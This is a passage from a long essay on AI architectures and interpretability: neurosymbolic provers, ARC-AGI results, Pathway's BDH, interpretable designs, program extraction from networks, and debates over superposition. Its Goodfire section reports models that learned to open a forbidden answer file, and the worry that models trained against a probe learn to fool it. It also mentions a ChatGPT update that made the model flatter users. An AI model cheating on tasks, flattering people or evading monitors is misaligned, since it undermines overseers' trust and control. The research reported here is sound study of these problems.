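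AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program from January 2024, is evidence for Marcus's view. Its language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a hand-written engine deduces what follows. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 14, while GPT-4, a leading general model at the time, solved none on its own.

Later results favour scaling. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker.

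Finding proofs now depends mostly on neural networks, and checkers such as Lean verify them. Lean contains very little guidance on finding proofs, so it isn't the kind of built-in expertise that Sutton warned against. A checker is also useful in training, because a system can use it to grade its own answers to millions of problems. But that works only where a machine can judge the answer. As LeCun and Manyika discuss, a machine can judge programs and proofs, but most other output needs a person to rate it.

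These systems therefore confirm a weak form of the neurosymbolic view, that networks do better with exact tools, but they don't support the idea that rules will replace networks. They appeal to people who want readable AI mainly because anyone can inspect the finished proof line by line, even though the network that found it is still opaque.

### Searching for programs

François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce that skill. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills instead. In 2019 he published a test of this, now called ARC-AGI-1, which uses small puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input and its output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, a grey column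 separates two panels, and the answer marks the squares that are filled in both.

Chollet, who forecast in 2017 that models would become more like programs, wants AI to solve such puzzles by writing programs. The system searches for a combination of basic operations, such as "rotate" or "find the largest shape", that turns every example input into the right output. The search is hard because 100 operations allow 10 billion possible five-step programs. If a network can narrow the choice to ten plausible operations at each step, only 100,000 remain. The resulting program is exact, and a short one made of named operations is easy to read.

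Results on the puzzles partly support Chollet. According to Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, systems with published designs have recently made progress in two broad ways. Some use a lot of computing power to search or sample with a frontier model, and others train specifically for the benchmark. The first approach is fairly close to what Chollet proposed, except that a huge language model guides the search.

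The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, has an annual contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026, and attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. This adaptation usually means a little extra gradient training on each new puzzle. But Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, had already reached 90.4 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the contest entries had to run offline, but they do show that a high score doesn't require specialised program search.

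ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be much harder for language models. It puts the solver into a small game without explaining the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent by early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

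That last result came from a set-up that lets a model keep notes for later use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scores 7.8 per cent when the set-up discards its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent when it keeps the reasoning and summarises older material. Chollet accepts general settings of this kind but rejects software built for the benchmark. So part of the apparent inability to learn on the job was a lack of memory, which developers could add without changing the model's weights.

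The Decoder also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. This is the kind of failure Marcus complained about, and it suggests that some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from practising similar games.

Chollet's tests have exposed weaknesses in AI models, but those weaknesses have mostly been temporary. He can fairly reply that models which write out and compare chains of reasoning have adopted part of his proposal. But these models still rely on large networks to do the reasoning, and what they write is a much less reliable guide to what they compute than a program would be.

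### Pathway's brain-inspired network

Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argues that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience and that reasoning shouldn't have to pass through words. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, she says the company began looking for a different architecture because memory and continual learning were bottlenecks. The result is BDH, short for "Dragon Hatchling".

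BDH is a large pool of neurons with two sorts of connection, as Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, explain. Ordinary gradient training sets the permanent connections. The temporary ones start at zero and change as the model reads, following a rule based on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb:

new strength from i to j = old strength + activity of i × activity of j

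If neuron i has an activity of 0.8 and neuron j then has an activity of 0.5, the connection from i to j grows by 0.4. The next time neuron i is fully active, it passes 0.4 on to neuron j. The model thus stores what it has read as connections between neurons.

Storing every link would take too much memory, because a version with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons and therefore over a billion possible links. BDH instead stores a compressed record of 256 numbers per neuron in each layer. Mathematically, this is a form of linear attention, related to the running-summary layers in Kimi K3, so calling BDH "post-transformer" exaggerates how much it differs from a transformer.

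Pathway also presents BDH as interpretable by design. Its neurons' activity can't be negative, and only about 5 per cent of them are active at any moment, so there is less to trace. In a model trained on translated debates of the European Parliament, Kosowski and colleagues looked for links between neurons that track a concept. One link grew stronger at mentions of currencies, in both English and French, and another at mentions of countries. They tested the currency link on 50 new sentences about currencies and 50 about other European politics. In well over 90 per cent of the possible pairs, the link was stronger for the currency sentence, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

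This result is promising, but like a probe, it shows only that the link correlates with mentions of currencies, not that weakening it would change the translation. With so many links to choose from, a few clear examples are also weak evidence about the rest. Kosowski and colleagues also had to recalculate the links from the neurons' past activity, because the working model stores only the compressed record.

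Kosowski and colleagues found that BDH rivalled transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on ordinary language tasks. The transformers followed the 2019 design of GPT-2.

Pathway's best-known result is BDH's score of 97.4 per cent on Sudoku Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. The company says this score comes from its own internal data (Pathway, 2026). It reported 0 per cent for "leading" language models, but these were o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, all about a year old when it published the comparison in March 2026. Davis and colleagues' much smaller transformer scores higher than BDH, although it also uses search, which Pathway says BDH does not. A conventional computer program solves all such puzzles.

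Repetition probably contributes a lot to the score. Like several other small puzzle solvers, BDH refines its answer by applying the same weights repeatedly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared networks on 500 of these puzzles and found that transformers that loop this way solved about half, while an ordinary transformer solved almost none. Training data also matters. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), another looping network stayed below 73 per cent after training on 1,000 puzzles and their variations, but reached 97.5 per cent after training on 3.8 million puzzles and with extra loops during the test. Pathway's announcement does not give the number of puzzles used to train BDH.

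The company's more serious evidence is *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, August 2026), which describes a version with 150 million parameters that reads the examples in an ARC puzzle into its memory, then runs its reasoning loop without writing anything out. The model solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (29.5 per cent) within two attempts. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

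Pathway claims that BDH-CQ costs less to run. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that each puzzle costs $0.0007, based on 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. They say this is about an eleventh of the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scores 34.2 per cent. But another part of the same paper gives $0.0027 per puzzle for the standard setting, with the same 118 correct answers, which would make BDH-CQ's cost only about a third of Luna's. The comparison also uses Pathway's hardware cost but OpenAI's selling price.

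Other small models besides BDH-CQ have also done well. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scored 45 per cent, though it costs $1.76 per puzzle because it must first train on examples from the test puzzles. CompressARC reached 20 per cent with only 76,000 parameters, according to ARC Prize.

The detailed tests in the August paper are more informative than the headline score, and they provide weak evidence for the kind of abstraction that critics find missing in language models. BDH-CQ could rotate a pattern and move it in all 72 trials, but it never succeeded in swapping two colours and moving the pattern. After examples with two to four bars, it sorted five bars almost perfectly but eight bars only once in 24 attempts. In 52 of a separate set of 160 tasks, it got only one or two of the three test inputs right, whereas a solver that had grasped the rule should usually get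 all three.

Pathway also claims that BDH "learns from every interaction" and can reach an advanced-beginner level at a new game in 20 minutes. But in BDH-CQ, only the temporary memory changes during use. The trained weights stay fixed, as they do in a transformer processing a prompt. Engdahl and colleagues compare this memory to attention. The memory may hold information more efficiently, but it doesn't provide lasting learning after release.

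The ARC-AGI-1 results seem sound. Seven of the nine authors work at Pathway, and the other two carried out what the paper calls an independent audit, without access to the weights. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, has also reproduced the score, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. But the exact update rules and training recipe of BDH-CQ are secret, so outsiders can test what the model does but not how it does it. Its reasoning also leaves no written trace, so although Pathway advertises interpretability, its model is for now harder to inspect in some ways than today's language models, which do leave one.

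Whether BDH can compete at scale is unknown. Pathway plans a model with 600 billion parameters, and Engdahl and colleagues write that early experiments between 1 billion and 600 billion confirm scaling laws like the transformer's, but they give no data. One reason for caution is that BDH relies on linear attention throughout, while the large models that use similar layers still keep some full or sparse attention. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that forms of attention designed to use less computation have so far either saved less than promised or performed worse.

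### An undiscovered learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, expects a more radical change. He thinks that a simple, powerful way of learning exists, that language models don't have it, and that someone will eventually find it. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million units with much the same structure, and Byrnes regards it as a single general learning algorithm. People had the same kind of brain before they invented farming, science and computers, so evolution can't have built in those skills. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in a few hours, without engineers collecting data or setting up a training course. Byrnes thinks this way of learning would need surprisingly little computing power.

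The brain proves that some physical system can learn this way, but researchers may not work out how by 2036. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on them have no practical use so far. A new algorithm would probably also start out weak, and developers would have good reason to combine it with language models, as they did with Mamba. Byrnes doubts that such mixtures would help. He expects a brain-like system to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete, and then to improve very fast. If so, the lack of a working prototype isn't strong evidence against him, but it also leaves very little to base a forecast on.

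This proposal is the most likely of the five to reduce gradient training to a minor role, though a brain-like algorithm might still use gradients. Such an algorithm, like the system Sutton hopes for, would not obviously be easier to interpret, because nobody would choose or name the concepts it learned.

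## The view that training stays while models are built from understandable parts

LeCun, Chollet and the other critics mostly want AI that learns better. Another group of researchers is fairly content with gradient descent as a way of learning, but wants people to decide more about a model's parts and what each one does. Their argument, in general form, runs like this:

1. Gradient descent is the best known way to set the weights of a large model.
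2. It does not force developers to build one large, opaque block.
3. Understanding a model is useful, because it helps people find faults, control behaviour, reuse parts and certify that a system does what it should.
4. Researchers know more every year about how networks work.
5. Developers will therefore choose more and more of a model's structure themselves, and let training fill it in.

Supporters disagree about how much of a model's structure people should choose. Guide Labs adds only a layer of named concepts, as in its model Steerling-8B. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants models that people can read from end to end, at least for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. Goodfire, an interpretability company, keeps the network's design unchanged and wants to control what the network learns from each example.

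### Testing the premises

Few people dispute that gradient descent is the best training method available. The evolution strategy described earlier has worked only at small scale, and even those methods below that produce a readable program start by training a network with gradient descent.

Gradient descent can also fit a readable design. Gao and colleagues describe additive models in which a small neural network handles each input separately. A model of heart disease might look like this:

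risk = base + f(age) + g(blood pressure)

Here f and g are the small networks. Training sets their weights, but each takes only one input, so a doctor can plot it as a curve and see, for example, exactly how much age adds to the risk.

Training is harder when the structure consists of either-or choices. Gradient descent relies on whether a slightly different weight would lower the error, but a line of code either reads a variable or doesn't, so there is no slight change to test. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) addressed this with a small transformer that developers can convert into Python code after training. Each part of the network starts by reading a blend of several variables, which gradually narrows to the single variable that the code will read.

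The sharpening can destroy what the network has learned. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such a network to add numbers. Partway through training, the blended version got 90.5 per cent of the answers completely right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2 per cent. *Learning Transformer Programs* also acknowledges that for many tasks where training doesn't find a perfect program, people can write one. So gradient descent is compatible with readable designs but is often bad at finding them.

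Knowledge of networks has grown, though not steadily. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes high hopes in 2023, when researchers first split a small network's activity into recognisable features. Disappointment followed in 2024 and 2025, when the features proved vaguer than they had seemed and different teams mapped the same model differently. Interest has since revived. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of a sample of neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. But if ordinary networks turn out to be readable, developers have less reason to adopt a special design.

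The weakest premise is that understanding is useful, because the conclusion needs it to be useful enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Lee and colleagues provide a good small test. One of their programs labels each number in a list with how often it appears, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. It scored 100 per cent on its test set, but an automatic search then found that it answered "six" when the list contained seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but could not give an answer above six, because no training example had needed a seven. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

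This is real debugging, but the automatic search found the fault, and the code was useful only for explaining it. In another task, explaining the fault didn't lead to a fix. The program had to list the numbers in [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] from most to least common, and returned [4, 4, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1]. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to the final scoring step, which used a correct count of the 4s to lower the score for 3. A larger program, trained on more and different examples, returned [4, 1, 1], again by misusing a correct count.

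For large models, the case depends more on hope. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Expert testers sensed something was off before the release, and it suggests that better tools might have helped OpenAI find the cause. That's plausible, but Goodfire sells such tools, and Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use maps of features for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. So far companies have redesigned transformers to save memory rather than to make them easier to understand.

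### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Understanding a model matters most when a wrong decision does serious harm, and Rudin's influential 2019 argument concerns such decisions. She objected to the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, its explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether their case is one of those. A simpler model that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary.

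One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that predict rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether the court applied these rules correctly and can object to the rules themselves, for instance because they treat young men and young women differently.

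Rudin expected such rules to exist because many models usually fit noisy data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She therefore considered the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. Pixels and tokens mean little by themselves, so a readable model of images or text would first have to derive meaningful features from them. Nobody has found a short list of rules that predicts the next word nearly as well as a transformer. Her argument gives courts and banks a good reason to avoid opaque models, but it doesn't show that a readable general-purpose model is possible.

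### Five ways to build structure into a language model

Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about language models. They argue that a model can be interpretable and still perform competitively, but note that researchers have tested most interpretable designs only at small or moderate scale. They sort these designs by five principles.

| Principle | What the developer builds in | Example | Drawback |
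|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Calculations with a form people can follow | Additive models, with a separate curve for each input | They express complicated patterns less well |
| Concept alignment | Internal values that stand for human concepts | Concept bottlenecks, such as the one in Steerling-8B | Information that fits no concept may be lost |
| Representational decomposability | Separate places for different kinds of information | Backpack models, which store several senses for each word | Meanings that combine in complicated ways may not fit |
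| Explicit modularisation | Distinct sub-networks and a router that chooses among them | Mixtures of experts whose router takes the task into account | Training has to keep all the experts in use |
| Latent sparsity induction | Pressure to use few connections or activations | Weight-sparse transformers | They run inefficiently on current chips and are hard to scale |

The Backpack model shows how much a design can reveal and how much it can leave hidden. For each word in its vocabulary, it learns a fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers) that tend to capture different aspects of the word's meaning. To predict the next word, it gives each of these vectors a weight of zero or more and adds them up:

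output = sum of (weight in this context × sense vector)

Because the sense vectors stay the same in every context, a developer can change one and have a good idea which predictions will change. But a transformer computes the weight given to each sense, and explaining why it weights one sense more than another is as hard as before.

The principles also differ in how much people decide. The designer of a concept bottleneck may choose the concepts, while the designer of a sparse network only limits the number of connections and lets training determine the structure. Sparse networks are easier to reconcile with Sutton's bitter lesson because people don't specify what the parts represent, but this also gives developers less control over what the parts will be.

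### Goodfire's intentional design

Thomas McGrath goes further in this direction in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He chooses no structure for the network and instead proposes using interpretability tools during training to control what it learns from each example.

McGrath gives the example of a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. McGrath uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a network's internal numbers as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment. He multiplies the gradient by each feature's direction to estimate which features training on the text would strengthen. For the pirate text, these include pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer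 could then keep what the text teaches about maths and discard the rest.

Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the network finds another way to learn the same habit, so McGrath's main principle is not to fight gradient descent. He says existing algorithms can select what a network learns without causing this workaround, but admits that they mostly shape fairly simple behaviour. He also admits that developers could solve the pirate example by other means, such as writing maths texts without pirates.

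Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a later, more practical experiment. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise internal signs of cheating, and says this sharply reduces cheating. So far it has tried the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones.

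Critics worry that a network trained to satisfy an interpretability tool will learn to fool it, and the online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises this concern about Goodfire's plans. McGrath accepts that this happens in simple versions of such training. In Goodfire's work on false statements, the probe reads a frozen copy of the network, so training can't rearrange the numbers the probe relies on, and he reports that it still worked after billions of tokens of training. He also suggests keeping some tools out of training and using them only for testing. Investors are convinced enough to have valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, so the company also has a large financial stake in the idea.

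McGrath argues that his approach respects the bitter lesson because it builds in no human ideas and can use more computing power to guide training. That is partly right, but someone or something has to label the features, and the guidance can't be more precise than the labels. If the approach succeeds, developers will have better control over models that, like today's, may have no separate parts and many unexplained numbers. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't mean that modular and readable models had replaced today's.

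### What became of Chollet's forecast

Chollet made a much bolder forecast in May 2017, in Keras' *The future of deep learning*. He expected models to combine neural networks, for recognising patterns, with ordinary programming elements like loops, lists and sorting routines, for reasoning. A system would assemble a new model for each task from a shared library. When several tasks needed similar components, it would write one general version and add it to the library, as programmers do. He wrote that gradient descent was "not going anywhere", but he expected it to train only the neural parts. A search process would assemble the parts, because nobody can compute a useful gradient for a whole program.

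Much of this has happened outside the network. Language models now write and run programs, call calculators and search engines, and use existing software libraries in their code. Ordinary transformers learned to write source code directly, although Chollet had thought it would be far more practical to generate networks with built-in programming elements. Developers mostly did without those elements.

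Developers reuse one large pretrained model for thousands of tasks by adapting it with instructions or a little extra training. They seldom assemble a model from a library of parts like his, though separately trained experts such as those in FlexOlmo come closer to it.

Chollet was therefore right that AI would combine networks with programs, but so far he has been wrong about where the programs would go. A person can read, test and rerun a script a model writes, but the network that wrote it remains opaque, as with the checked proofs.

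### Turning a trained network into a program

It may also be possible to get a program out of a network after training it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for simple tasks on lists of numbers. Their group included the physicist Max Tegmark, and they called the method MIPS. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state h:

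h_new = f(h, x)

output = g(h_new)

Here x is the current item, and f and g are small neural networks. MIPS turns them into Python in four steps.

1. *Train a small network.* MIPS tries networks of increasing size until one gets every test example right, then looks for the smallest that still does.
2. *Simplify the weights.* Many different sets of weights produce identical behaviour, since one can rotate or stretch the internal numbers and undo the change in the next calculation. MIPS looks for a version in which the numbers interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
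3. *Find the separate states.* In a successful case, the values of h fall into tight clusters. If they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so they can be rewritten as 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2. The network was really storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. *Fit formulas.* With whole numbers or bits in place of h, f and g become look-up tables. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas into a Python loop.

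For adding two binary numbers, the states form four clusters, which stand for two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. If s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, the program MIPS found amounts to this:

new digit = 1 if carry + s + t is odd, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t is more than 1, otherwise 0

This is the addition method children learn at school, applied to binary numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The ability to prove such results, which testing cannot establish, is the strongest argument for readable models.

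The second step, simplification, can make an unreadable program readable. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without simplification produced a working Python program full of constants such as 190, 480 and −187, with five variables that all affected one another. With simplification, the Python program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess the rule from examples and write a program, solved 30, and 13 tasks were solved only by MIPS. The comparison favors MIPS, because GPT-4 Turbo had only very short example lists and three attempts, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples each. The researchers had also dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks even though it had a perfect network for each. In some cases,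 a few wrong entries in the look-up table spoiled the formula. In others, such as finding the most common number, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which don't fall into clusters.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) later extended the approach to transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translate a small transformer into a program with a line for every path that information can take through it, then delete whatever makes little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation had 16,201,616 lines. The final program had three, which calculate each character's share of the string and pick the largest.

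Huang and colleagues trained their networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. When a network handled the longer inputs, they could usually extract a program that matched it at least 90 per cent of the time, succeeding on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 artificial languages. They could not do this for networks that failed on the longer inputs, plausibly because those networks had learned a collection of shortcuts instead of a rule.

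Whole language models are much harder, so Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, work on one kind of part, the attention head, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 which tokens each head attends to in sample texts and asked it to write Python programs that reproduce the pattern. The programs for four models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, cost about $150 in total. Replacing a quarter of the heads with the best-fitting programs raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16 per cent.

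A 16 per cent rise in perplexity adds about 0.15 to the loss. In the Chinchilla scaling law, using a hundred times more computing power lowers the loss by about 0.2, so even the best result makes the model substantially worse, although the two figures come from different kinds of text. Hayes and colleagues also replaced the easiest heads first. Many of these attend mostly to the first token and do very little, and in one model, deleting them was no worse than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. The programs reproduce only which tokens a head attends to, while neural weights still determine what it copies.

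*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes another way that replacing parts of a model with programs can mislead. The researchers replaced two attention heads in GPT-2 with programs and retrained the model until it behaved correctly on a small task. They could then remove both programs without changing the model's decision, because other parts of the model determined it. Methods with formal guarantees avoid such mistakes, but according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), they still work only on small models. Since MIPS, researchers have extended program extraction from small recurrent networks to small transformers and parts of real language models, but not to a whole one.

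### When no short program exists

A short program can do binary addition, but many other tasks may not have one. Suppose a task is to answer yes or no based on 20 yes-or-no facts. The facts can be combined in 2^20, or about a million, ways, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tasks of this kind. But there are fewer than 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so almost none of these tasks has a program that short. For most of them, the shortest program is about as long as a table of all million answers.

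Real tasks have enough regularity for networks to learn them from examples, but they can also be full of particulars that no rule predicts. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but no rule leads from "go" to "went", so any program that forms past tenses has to store it. The things people write about include an enormous number of such particulars. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data vary so much. According to Xataka, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said in 2024 that he doubted anyone would ever interpret the inside of neural networks. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Anthropic's Chris Olah as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

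Supporters can reply that a readable model doesn't have to be short. At an invented ratio of one line for every million parameters, a program version of Kimi K3 would have 2.8 million lines. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than ten times as many. Nobody has read it all, but programmers can maintain it because each part has a job that someone can describe. A table of irregular verbs would have such a job, but a million numbers that together make an essay slightly more persuasive might not. Nobody could prove those numbers correct, since there is no exact definition of a persuasive essay.

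A more modest reply is that developers need readable programs only for some of what a model does. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models may contain small programs for particular jobs, and cite the induction head, which researchers have already found. This mechanism looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, so if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the model can complete the name the next time "Ada" appears. The example is encouraging for anyone who wants readable AI, but it gives less support to the argument that developers will choose the structure themselves, because induction heads emerged in ordinary transformers through ordinary training, without anyone designing them.

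## The view that ordinary networks can be understood as they are

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, argues that most neurons in an ordinary network already have jobs a person can describe. It says researchers missed this because their tools were weak and the networks they studied were badly built. If that's right, induction heads are less of an exception than they seem, and developers have less reason to redesign models for readability, because gradient descent already produces readable parts.

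Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced the best-known examples of tangled neurons, and he started the OpenAI project that could explain only 1.7 per cent of neurons in 2023. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

### The detour through sparse autoencoders

If networks store concepts in superposition, single neurons are the wrong thing to study, and researchers have to separate the overlapping concepts first. For several years their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, the kind McGrath used on the pirate text. It is a second network, trained on the activity of the first. Let x be the activity of one layer. A basic autoencoder computes:

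f = ReLU(Ux + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f holds the features and is usually many times longer than x, while x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts U, V, b and c to reduce this score:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the pentagon example, where a network stored five features in two dimensions, an ideal autoencoder would take the two numbers and output which of the five features was present.

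But the score only rewards lists that are accurate and mostly zeros. It doesn't measure whether the original network uses the same features, and researchers have to choose λ and the length of f themselves. That may partly explain why different teams got different maps of the same model.

The autoencoder's features at first seemed far clearer than individual neurons. When Anthropic researchers examined a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which Cammarata says meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But Astral Codex Ten explains that, on closer inspection, a feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

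Goodfire once ran a public demonstration that let people adjust the features of an autoencoder for Llama 3, Meta's language model, and watch the effect. A February 2026 note on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* marks the demonstration as deprecated. The company hasn't dropped autoencoders altogether, since McGrath's essay dates from the same month.

Another result weakened the case for autoencoders before Cammarata's essay appeared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features for tracing circuits, the sets of connected parts that produce a particular output. It found that neurons were just as sparse a basis, so an explanation in terms of neurons needn't be longer. If so, training an autoencoder as a second network adds work and new errors for little gain.

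### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* gives two more examples, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner, and adds that round shapes inhibit the neuron. A fox's face also activates it, but a dobermann's doesn't, according to Hindustan Times. Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours before he noticed the pattern, and he says noticing it took about five seconds.

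An ingenious person can find something in common among almost any set of objects after the fact. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, and suggests the link could be that Italy produces them all. That label would be convincing if the neuron also responded to Italian warships and ignored Japanese sports cars. "V shape" does fairly well on this kind of test because it also accounts for the pool table and the effect of round shapes.

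Early readers took the essay to mean that the neuron detected V shapes instead of cats and cars. Head Topics reports that on 30 October Cammarata revised it to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a more modest claim, because someone who knew only about the V shape might not guess which V-shaped things activate the neuron most.

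Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. This is a stronger objection than the new label for one neuron, because storing a concept this way is useful only if something retrieves it.

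Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added ordinary architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If lack of space forced networks to represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most.

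This experiment varies the factor that superposition is supposed to depend on, but its result rests on one researcher's judgement of what is easy to interpret, in an image network that is tiny by current standards. It also doesn't refute the finding from Elhage and colleagues' toy networks that superposition can happen, since the dispute is about how common it is in networks that people use.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

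Cammarata calls his alternative explanation recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that has learned one pattern extends to related patterns, then to patterns related to those. He describes a neuron in a language model that started by detecting the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well conclude that it detected two unrelated patterns.

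Some neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of inputs are even simpler. In an extract that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that mostly fired on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

Under superposition, the network groups a neuron's meanings only because they rarely occur together, so knowing one gives no clue to the others. Under recursive generalisation, each meaning leads to the next, but a series of small, sensible steps can end far from the first meaning. Nobody could predict "do it yourself" from the label "iy", for example. Knowing how a neuron acquired its meanings helps explain them, but the neuron may still be hard to describe.

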